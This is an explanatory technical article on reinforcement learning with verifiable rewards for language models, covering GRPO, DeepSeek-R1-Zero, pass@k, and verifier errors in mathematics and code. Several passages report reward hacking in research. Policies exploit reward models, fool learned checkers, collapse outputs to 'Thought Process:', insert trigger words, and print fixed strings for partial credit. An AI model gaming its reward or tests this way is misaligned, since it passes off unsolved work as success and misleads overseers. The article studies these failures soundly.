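# Sparse verifiable rewards in reinforcement learning of language models for reasoning

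## What is a verifiable reward, and how does a language model learn from it?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a solution to, for example, a competition mathematics problem. A program called the verifier compares the final answer with the known one and returns a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Training then makes responses like the correct ones more probable and responses like the wrong ones less probable. This method requires no worked solutions for the model to copy and no grading of its reasoning.

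*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training openly released models, introduced the name RLVR. Its training recipe kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method used to make chatbots helpful and polite. But it replaced RLHF's reward model, a second neural network that learns from human preferences to score responses, with a verification function. A model in training tends to find the flaws in a neural network that grades it, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gave this as a reason for not using such networks in its reasoning training. In his review of 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of building a language model (quoted in Willison, 2025).

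### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. From the problem and whatever text already follows it, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random in those proportions, appends it and runs the model again, until an end-of-text token comes up or the response hits a length limit. Because of the random draws, two runs on one problem usually produce two different responses, and one may be right where the other is wrong. The probability of a whole response y to a problem x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

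π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The letter π stands for "policy", which in reinforcement learning means a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *DéjàQ* (2026) treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The policy is therefore the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a problem. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning.

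By that point the model has learned much by imitation. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next token in a large collection of text, and supervised fine-tuning does the same with example responses to instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write imitation and reinforcement learning as a single formula, in which training raises the log-probability of each token in proportion to a weight. In imitation, the text comes from a fixed collection and every token has weight 1, whatever its quality. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the text and the reward determines the weight, which can be negative.

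This means that each training problem needs only a final answer, not a worked solution. The policy may reach that answer by any route, whereas supervised fine-tuning, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out, holds it to one given path. DeepSeek-AI also argued that human-written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model would need to learn, and that copying people limits a model to the level of their examples. However, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, describes the feedback in RLVR as "weak but scalable" compared with the richer labels of supervised fine-tuning, and treats it as an open question when right-or-wrong marks are statistically sufficient.

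### One training step

The quantity that RLVR tries to maximise is the expected reward:

J = E[r]

Here r is the reward, and the average is over the training problems and the responses the policy would sample for them. For a reward that is always 0 or 1, the average on a single problem is the success rate p, the probability that one response is correct. Maximising J therefore means raising the average success rate on the training problems.

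The verifier is an ordinary program, so there is no slope to follow from its mark back into the text. The way round this is an old one, the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992. The expected reward on a problem is the sum, over all possible responses, of π(y | x) times r. Only the first factor depends on the model's parameters, and the gradient (the slope with respect to those parameters) of π equals π times the gradient of log π. So

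gradient of J = E[r × gradient of log π(y | x)]

The right-hand side is an average over sampled responses, so trainers can estimate it by sampling responses and scoring them. They then raise the log-probability of each response in proportion to its reward.

Applied directly to a reward of 0 or 1, this rule trains the model to imitate its own correct answers and ignore its wrong ones. In practice, trainers first subtract a baseline, a number close to the reward they expect on that problem. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better a response scored than the baseline. Subtracting a fixed baseline leaves the gradient unchanged on average, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to 1, so changing every response's reward by the same amount has no net effect. But it makes an estimate from a small sample much less noisy, and it gives wrong answers a negative weight.

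Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of RLHF, gets its baseline from a second network, often as large as the policy, trained to predict the final reward from a partial response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and takes the baseline from the policy's other attempts at the same problem. A GRPO step works as follows.

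1. The trainer draws a batch of problems and samples G responses to each from the policy. Each response is a rollout, and the G rollouts for one problem form a group.
2. The verifier marks every rollout 0 or 1.
3. Within each group, the software computes the advantage of rollout i as A_i = (r_i − mean) / std, where mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. An optimiser changes the model's parameters so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable in their contexts, and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

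If 4 rollouts in a group of 16 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The 16 advantages sum to zero. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be about +3.87 and each of the others would get about −0.26, so a rare success is strongly reinforced. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, a problem that much of the later research addresses.

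Two safeguards limit how far the model moves. Clipping uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the rollout was sampled. Once this ratio passes a set limit in the direction the advantage favours, clipping removes the incentive to push it further. The KL penalty subtracts a term from the objective that grows as the model drifts from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself.

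GRPO's advantage over PPO seems to be mostly that it needs less memory and less tuning. In DeepSeek-AI's comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at its usual default value, but came close once the researchers tuned that setting. PPO still needs memory for the extra network, and that network has a hard task, since a long response may later revise or contradict what it began with. Wang and colleagues describe two later recipes that modify the GRPO formula. OLMo 3 and Magistral both drop the KL penalty, and OLMo 3 also drops the division by the standard deviation. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (October 2026) still describes GRPO as the predominant way to implement RLVR.

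### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025, made the method famous. DeepSeek trained it by applying GRPO directly to a base model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning first. The better-known DeepSeek-R1 was instead first fine-tuned on a small set of worked examples, called cold-start data. R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for format, which required the response to put its reasoning between designated tags.

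Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 512 responses. To save time, the system sampled 8,192 responses at once and split them into 16 such batches, so the later updates in each round used responses from a slightly outdated policy, which is the situation clipping is designed to handle. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long until step 8,200 and up to 65,536 after that. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million graded responses. It took roughly 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek-AI put the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding the base model.

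During training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several samples raised accuracy to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%. Responses also grew longer, although the reward had no term for length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Accuracy and length jumped at step 8,200, when the trainers doubled the length limit, so some of the final score came from allowing longer responses.

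It is harder to tell how much of this the base model already contained. DeepSeek-AI removed training texts that shared ten-word sequences with the test questions, but acknowledged that paraphrases could have remained. It also noted that the pre-training data included a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model could generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, made a similar point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* (2025), saying that the method needs a model that is already decent at guessing. DeepSeek's model scored 15.6% at the start of reinforcement learning.

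These scores are now out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's AIME leaderboard in April 2026 with 98.13%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because results have saturated. Epoch AI, a research group, also finds that several models score above 95% on the easier levels of competition problems.

### One attempt or many: pass@1 and pass@k

The AIME percentages are pass@1 scores, which give the probability that a single sampled response is correct, averaged over the problems in the test. DeepSeek-AI estimated pass@1 by sampling 64 responses to each AIME problem and taking the fraction that were correct.

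Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If the success rate on a problem is p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.156 and k = 16, this gives a 93% chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one correct one, even though the policy solves the problem less than one time in six.

The formula overestimates pass@k when it is applied to an average success rate over problems of unequal difficulty, which affects the conclusions researchers later draw from the measure. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper on OpenAI's early programming model Codex that made pass@k standard, shows three example problems on which the model's success rates were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts at each, the formula gives near certainty of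 solving the first, an 84% chance of solving the second and a 5% chance of solving the third, for an average of 63%. The average success rate on one attempt is 36%, and putting that figure into the formula would give 99%. The true average is lower because extra attempts add little on the easy problem and barely help with the hard one. Codex's actual scores show the same effect. It solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred, whereas a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them if every problem had been equally hard.

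In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the general case. On each of 128 MATH problems, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Average pass@k over the problems approached 1 far more slowly, along a power law, because a small share of problems had success rates very close to zero and accounted for most of the remaining failures. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, write the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts as proportional to k^(−α), with α commonly between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. Pass@k at large k therefore mostly measures performance on the hardest problems, about which pass@1 reveals little.

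To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues sampled n = 200 responses per problem and counted the number c that were correct. They then computed the chance that a random selection of k from those n would include at least one correct response, which is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Putting the measured success rate, c/n, into the single-problem formula is simpler but gives estimates that are too low on average.

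### Why researchers call the reward sparse

Supervised fine-tuning on a worked solution of a thousand tokens provides a thousand targets, one for each position, while RLVR provides only one bit for a rollout of the same length, given at the end, indicating whether the answer is correct. In the R1-Zero run, a single accuracy reward could cover more than 30,000 tokens.

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In a correct response, the step that solved the problem is reinforced no more than the filler around it, and Kambhampati objected that dead ends earn the same reward as the productive parts. In a wrong response, nine sound steps become less probable along with the one arithmetic error. Some of this evens out over many rollouts, because steps that appear more often in correct responses than in wrong ones become more probable on balance. But separating useful steps from the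 rest takes many samples.

A 0-or-1 reward gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Meir and colleagues describe a short program that should report whether any two numbers in a list lie within a certain distance of each other. The model's version compares only neighbouring numbers. It passes three of the four tests and fails on the list 1, 5, 1.2, where the two close numbers are not adjacent. Adding a second loop would fix the program, but it still gets a reward of 0, the same as an empty file.

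## How is correctness checked in mathematics and in code, and what does one bit leave out?

A mathematics verifier checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* required the answer in a set format, such as inside a box drawn by a LaTeX command, so that a simple program could find it.

1. The verifier copies out the text inside the box.
2. It tidies that text, for instance by removing stray spaces, and reads it as a number or a formula.
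3. It compares the result with the reference answer and sets the reward.

Xin (2026) tested four such checkers in *Where the Verifier Fails*. One looks for identical text, then for numbers within 0.01% of each other, and then uses the algebra package SymPy to test whether two expressions are equal.

DeepSeek's training problems suited this kind of check. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the problems included 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, each with a number, expression or equation as its answer. There were also 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The science questions had four to eight options, so a blind guess would earn the reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

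*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoids most of the parsing. Its developers had a language model rewrite the questions so that every answer would be an integer. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asks for a + b + c. This produced 17,000 problems whose answers are easy to read, but some wrong answers can now be marked correct. For example, the correct answer (1 + √5)/2 becomes 8, but so does the wrong answer (2 + √3)/3.

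*DAPO* also gives wrong answers −1 instead of 0, which makes no difference to GRPO's advantages. The new reward is 2r − 1, so the group's mean m becomes 2m − 1 and its standard deviation s becomes 2s. The advantage is then

((2r − 1) − (2m − 1)) / 2s = (r − m) / s

as before. In recipes that skip the division by the standard deviation, the same change doubles every advantage.

### Running code against tests

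For code, the verifier runs the program on inputs the model has not seen and compares each output with the expected one. The program must pass every test to earn the reward. DeepSeek's supplement gives the total as 17,000 coding prompts in one place, but elsewhere lists 17,000 competition problems plus 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub. The tests for the competition problems also measure speed, so a correct but slow program can fail.

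Good tests are harder to obtain than reference answers. For its cold-start data, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. Neither competition site publishes its tests, so the researchers used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write programs that generate test inputs, including inputs large enough to make slow solutions run out of time. They then ran solutions known to be correct and discarded any test that these solutions failed. From the rest, they kept tests that exposed faults in solutions known to be wrong.

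### Proofs

DeepSeek left proofs out of its mathematics problems because they are hard to check. A proof has no final answer to match. Proof assistants such as Lean remove this difficulty when the model writes its proof in a formal language, because Lean's kernel checks every logical step and accepts or rejects the whole proof. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) lists formal proofs beside final-answer mathematics among the domains where developers have applied RLVR extensively. DeepSeek's reason for excluding proofs therefore no longer applies to theorems stated formally.

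Translating a problem from ordinary language into a formal statement remains a weak point. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, points out that the kernel certifies the formal statement, which may not be what the problem meant. The survey cites an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including trivially true statements and unprovable ones. In training, a model would be rewarded for an empty proof of a trivial statement and could never earn a reward on an unprovable one.

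Lean can also help check ordinary answers. JURY-RL, a method in the same survey, uses no reference answers. Instead, it uses a Lean proof to decide whether the most common answer in a group gets the reward. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with reference answers. JURY-RL's translate-and-prove pipeline had a precision of 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

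### Why developers preferred rules, and what format rewards do

DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which can't be checked by rules. The score from its helpfulness model kept rising during training while performance on Codeforces problems fell. This is reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage. Retraining a reward model to fix such flaws also takes computing power and complicates the training system.

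DeepSeek avoided process reward models for the same reasons. These models score each reasoning step, so they could in principle assign credit to individual steps, which a single bit cannot do. Later results support DeepSeek's caution. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 43% of the reward gained by training against a process reward model vanished once researchers rephrased the responses, so much of the gain came from wording. In another, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 71% to 31% after training with a process reward model as the reward.

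R1-Zero's format reward encourages the model to put its reasoning between tags, so that software and human readers can separate it from the answer. When every rollout in a group uses the tags, all receive the same format reward, which cancels out of the advantages. But if all the answers are wrong and only some rollouts use the tags, the format reward alone determines the advantages, and the model learns only to use the tags. DeepSeek-R1 also had a reward for the share of words in the target language, because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. This reward made responses more readable but slightly lowered coding performance.

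### Correct work that earns nothing

Rule-based checkers make most of their errors by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on mathematics datasets. Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. For example, a checker may not recognise that "180 minutes" equals "3 hours". The share of correct answers rejected was 22% on one harder dataset, and it tended to be higher when a stronger model wrote the answers.

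Many of the failures have trivial causes. Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and tested whether each checker still accepted them. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. Whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures in that library's default configuration. These percentages are not error rates for real training, because a model would not produce the variants in the same proportions.

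Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined real responses. Of 226,000 that a widely used checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct according to both of the language models used to review them, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake. The errors also made the reward sparser. Early in one training run, the checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the problems, whereas the true figure was about 35%. For the other 15% or so, the model learned nothing from the group of rollouts because the checker had rejected every correct one.

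A length limit can have a similar effect. By default, a response cut off at the limit gets the same penalty as a wrong answer, even if its reasoning is sound. When *DAPO* excluded such responses from the update, its model's AIME 2024 score rose from 30% to 36%.

One remedy is to have a small language model recheck only the rejected answers. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, this raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and increased training time by about a quarter. But when they fine-tuned the second checker to make it more accurate, the policy learned to produce incorrect outputs that the checker accepted. Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case, in which a language model judged the answers and 94% of the policy's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is thus a poor guide to how reliable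 it will be in training.

In code, the equivalent fault is a test that requires something the task doesn't specify. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues for training. Two language models reviewed each test condition, and an error counted only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the issue. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had such a test. One issue called for a warning to users without specifying its text, but the hidden test required the original developers' exact sentence. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because of the wording.

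These faults are more common in tasks that look hard. In the training sample, 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. A success rate of zero may therefore reflect a bad test rather than a hard problem.

### Wrong work that earns the reward

An answer matcher, like any method that checks only results, accepts a correct answer whether the model derived it, guessed it, or made two errors that cancelled out. Gupta and Joshi report that one model exploited this kind of gap on a benchmark that asks for a general rule inferred from examples but checks only the labels the rule produces. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, the model listed the labels individually instead of stating a rule. Because of such cases, some researchers also grade the reasoning when they evaluate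 trained models.

Answer matchers can also accept wrong answers. In Xin's audit, the checker that allows a difference of 0.01% accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct value was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The other three checkers accepted no off-by-one answers.

Weak tests are the more common problem. In Zhang and colleagues' cleaned set of SWE-Gym tasks, 26% of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. This strict count included a patch only if running an example showed that it broke existing behaviour. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used a stricter set of about 105 tests per task and found 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. On closer inspection, 48% of these programs were wrong. In most of the other cases the stricter tests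 were at fault, so even a hundred tests per task can't reliably show whether a program is correct.

### What the errors do to training

If errors strike at random, their effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b. A wrong answer then earns a on average and a correct one earns 1 − b, so the gap between them is

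J = 1 − a − b

instead of 1. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J is 0.7, and the signal is weaker but still points the right way. At J = 0 the reward carries no information, and below 0 it favours wrong answers. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions cost Qwen2.5-7B less than four points on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH (72.0% against 75.9%). The formula is not the whole story, however, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped.

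Errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage, because the policy can learn the pattern. Egashira and colleagues trained small models on decimal sums with a correct verifier and then added faults to it. Random errors and wrongful rejections mostly delayed learning. For example, when the verifier rejected answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and kept improving.

Wrongful acceptance was different. When any response containing "Certainly" earned the reward, the model put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off at 64%. When the word was "python", the model began writing imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. These outcomes depended on how often the model already produced the trigger, how much extra reward it brought, and whether the accompanying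 behaviour interfered with solving the problem. The initial error rate did not predict them.

This may explain why studies of weak tests in real code training disagree. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 MBPP tasks with either the original or the stricter tests. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the two versions finished only 0.2 points apart on new problems. The wrong programs were varied, already present in the base model's output, and no more frequent after 400 steps, so the policy had not learned a repeatable way to exploit the tests. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), however, reports a sudden drop in test accuracy midway through training after problems with weak tests were added. The cause of that drop is less certain because the problems changed as well as the tests. Zhang's evidence is also limited because the models and runs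 were small.

Cleaning up tests that reject correct work seems to help. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on either 512 original SWE-Gym tasks or 512 audited ones of matched difficulty, with three runs of each. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two software repair benchmarks, although individual runs overlapped on both. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved brought no such gain. Those tasks had contributed almost nothing to the updates, whereas flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the groups that had any signal.

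*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, and proposes separate audits of correctness. A higher benchmark score does not prove that the rewards are sound either. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards, but did little for models from other families. One disputed explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test, since it could complete 55% of the problems when given 60% of each problem's text. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use a Qwen model.

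### Partial credit for code

An obvious way to make the reward for code less sparse is to set it to the share of tests passed. *Beyond Binary* (2026) argues for rewards of this kind because they come from running the program and need no learned reward model. The program that compares only neighbouring numbers passes three of its four tests, so its reward would be 0.75 instead of 0.

An all-or-nothing reward favours only complete solutions, while rewarding the share of tests passed also favours programs that handle the easy cases. Suppose a group of four contains a correct program, the neighbour-comparing program and two programs that fail every test. With all-or-nothing rewards, the correct program has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. With the share of tests passed, the advantages are +1.26, +0.70, −0.98 and −0.98, so the flawed program also becomes more probable. This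 helps if the model later adds the missing loop, but hurts if it keeps producing programs that only compare neighbours.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared rewards for the share of tests passed with all-or-nothing rewards across several base models and algorithms. Rewarding the share of tests passed made the signal less sparse but did not reliably improve final performance. They found that this share is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct, and that partly correct programs in the same group can produce model updates that cancel out. Some trainers use partial credit only as a first stage, then switch to all-or-nothing rewards.

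Partial credit can also teach a model to earn that credit without solving the problem. *Agnostics* (2025), which presents a method for training models to code in less common programming languages, tested a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without an error but gave the wrong output. Reward from this partial credit grew faster than reward from correct solutions. The model often announced a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0".

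## Why does a group of answers teach nothing when all fail or all pass?

If all G rollouts in a GRPO group earn the same reward c, the group's mean is also c, so the numerator of every advantage is c − c = 0. The update weights each rollout by its advantage, so the reward part of the gradient for that problem is zero, whether all the rollouts failed (c = 0) or passed (c = 1).

The formula also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is zero too, so each advantage is 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set it to zero. Others add a tiny constant to the denominator, which has the same result. When every reward r is 0 or 1, r² = r, so a group with mean reward m has variance m − m² = m(1 − m). *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this identity to show that the variance is zero only at m = 0 or m = 1, where all the rewards agree.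 A single rollout that differs from the rest therefore gives the group some signal.

Responses with the same reward can differ in quality. In a group where every rollout fails, and so has zero advantage, one rollout may have missed the answer by a single mistake and another may be gibberish. *TRCA* (2026), a paper on training agents, points out that final outcomes give no way to rank such rollouts.

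### How often it happens

The rollouts are independent draws from the policy. On a problem with success rate p, all G of them succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a zero-advantage group, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) also gives it, is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
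| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 10.0% | 1.0% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | under 0.01% |

Larger groups help, but on very hard problems the chance of seeing a success grows only in proportion to the number of rollouts. When the success rate p is far below 1/G, a group of G rollouts has about a G × p chance of containing any success, so doubling the group size doubles that chance. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a trainer needs n rollouts such that (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or roughly 3/p. At p = 0.001 that is about 3,000 rollouts, or 187 groups of 16.

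A single all-fail group is weak evidence that the policy cannot solve a problem. With 16 rollouts, a policy that solves a problem 17% of the time will fail all of them about one time in twenty.

### One success among fifteen failures

Putting the variance m(1 − m) into the advantage formula gives √((1 − m)/m) for a correct rollout and −√(m/(1 − m)) for a wrong one. For one success in 16 rollouts, these are the +3.87 and −0.26 given earlier. By symmetry, a single failure among fifteen successes gets −3.87.

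Without the division by the standard deviation, which OLMo 3 omits, the lone success gets +0.94 and each failure −0.06. A higher learning rate could offset the smaller advantages, but the relative weight of problems also changes. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, write the update for one problem as a weight times a direction. The direction is the average gradient of log π over the correct rollouts minus the average over the wrong ones. If m is the fraction of rollouts that are correct, the weight is √(m(1 − m)) with the division and m(1 − m) without it. A problem solved once in 16 attempts therefore gets 48% of the weight of a problem solved eight times with the division, and 23% without it. Both weights are zero when all rollouts fail or all pass, so dropping the division still gives those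 groups no weight.

It is unclear which version is better. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) leaves the division out because, with it, the advantage of a rare success grows without limit as p falls, although in a group of G answers it can't exceed √(G − 1). A large weight on a lone success is also dangerous if that success was a fluke. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a geometry problem on which the rewarded rollouts stated the right answer with no reasoning. After 58 steps of training on that problem alone, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average response had shrunk from 511 tokens to 46, and the model's MATH-500 score had fallen from 65.0% to 48.4%. Training on one problem exaggerates the damage, since the batch contains no other problems to counteract it.

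Whether to divide may matter little in ordinary training. Heckel and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number. Its accuracy rose from 2.5% to about 74% with both GRPO and RLOO, a related method that omits the division. Davis and Recht (2025) offer a reason in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* With large groups, training without the division performs gradient ascent on the average of p, while GRPO performs it on the average of 2 arcsin √p, a function that also rises with p but is steeper near 0 and 1. Both averages are highest when the model always solves every problem, and Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer GRPO's version.

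### The exact gradient also fades

So far the missing signal looks like bad luck in sampling, which unlimited rollouts would cure. They would cure only part of it. The success rate p is the sum of π(y | x) over all correct responses y, so the identity behind REINFORCE gives

gradient of p = p × (average gradient of log π(y | x) over correct responses)

The average on the right is the update the model would get from imitating its own correct responses. Reinforcement learning multiplies it by p, so at p = 0.001 the exact gradient, even without sampling error, is a thousandth of the imitation gradient. The gradient also shrinks as p approaches 1. This is because the gradient of log π averages to zero over all responses, so the gradient of p also equals −(1 − p) times its average over wrong responses.

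In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that, for any bounded reward, the size of the exact gradient on a problem is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the network and the response length. For a 0-or-1 reward, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a reward of 1.

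To check that sampling was not the cause, they built small classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on inputs whose correct label started with very low probability. With supervised training, the networks learned the same inputs quickly. The networks were tiny by current standards, but the experiment rules out sampling, the most natural alternative explanation.

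A model with one parameter shows how slow this gets. Let the success rate be p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the only parameter. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Gradient ascent moves z at that rate, and p moves p(1 − p) times as fast as z, so

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, derived the same squared terms for a toy problem in reinforcement learning. Solving the equation for the time it takes to get from a starting rate p₀ to one half gives

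T = 1/p₀ + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) − 1/(1 − p₀)

For small p₀ the first term dominates, so the wait grows as 1/p₀. When p₀ = 0.001, the wait is 1,013 units of time. About half of that is spent raising p from 0.1% to 0.2%, and 89% has passed by the time p reaches 1%. On a chart, p seems to stay flat for a long time and then jump suddenly, although the learning rule never changes.

| Starting success rate | Gradient of p | GRPO, very large groups | Imitating correct answers |
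|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 20 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 63 | 7.9 |

The units depend on the learning rate, so the growth down each column matters more than the differences across a row. The GRPO column uses the equation from *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), where dividing by the standard deviation changes the exponents from 2 to 3/2, so the wait grows only as 1/√p₀. That improvement requires groups large enough to contain successes. With G = 16 and p far below 1/16, almost every group with any signal has exactly one success, whose advantage is fixed at 3.87. The average update then shrinks in proportion to p again, and the 1/p plateau returns, about a quarter as long as it would be without the division.

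Imitation avoids the plateau because its data do not depend on p. Schaul and colleagues attribute the extra factor of p to the reinforcement learner generating its own training data, little of which is useful when the learner performs poorly.

The 1/p rule treats each problem in isolation, but in real training all problems share the network's parameters, so progress on easier ones can raise p on a hard problem that has never produced a success. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, prove for a simplified transformer that this works when difficulty rises gradually, and that long plateaus return when there are large gaps in difficulty. Sharing parameters can also hurt, as in Schaul and colleagues' toy problem, where learning one task held back another. The 1/p rule is best read as the wait when progress on other problems doesn't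 help.

### Would a different baseline help?

The exact zero comes from GRPO's choice of baseline. With no baseline, each rollout's weight is its reward. An all-fail group still contributes nothing, but an all-pass group makes all its responses more probable. Little of this update improves the model, because the exact gradient is small near p = 1 and most of the update is noise. Updates without a baseline are also erratic on hard problems. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) analyzes the single-rollout case, where the update is zero with probability 1 − p and outsized otherwise.

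PPO uses a learned baseline, so it can still update the policy when every rollout fails. Suppose the value network predicts a reward of 0.1 on a problem and all 16 rollouts fail. In the simplest version of PPO, each rollout gets an advantage of −0.1. The update only makes those 16 wrong responses less probable, and on a hard problem most of the freed probability goes to other wrong responses. As the value network trains on repeated failures, its prediction falls towards zero and the advantages shrink with it. Razin and colleagues' theorem also covers PPO at the start of each round of updates.

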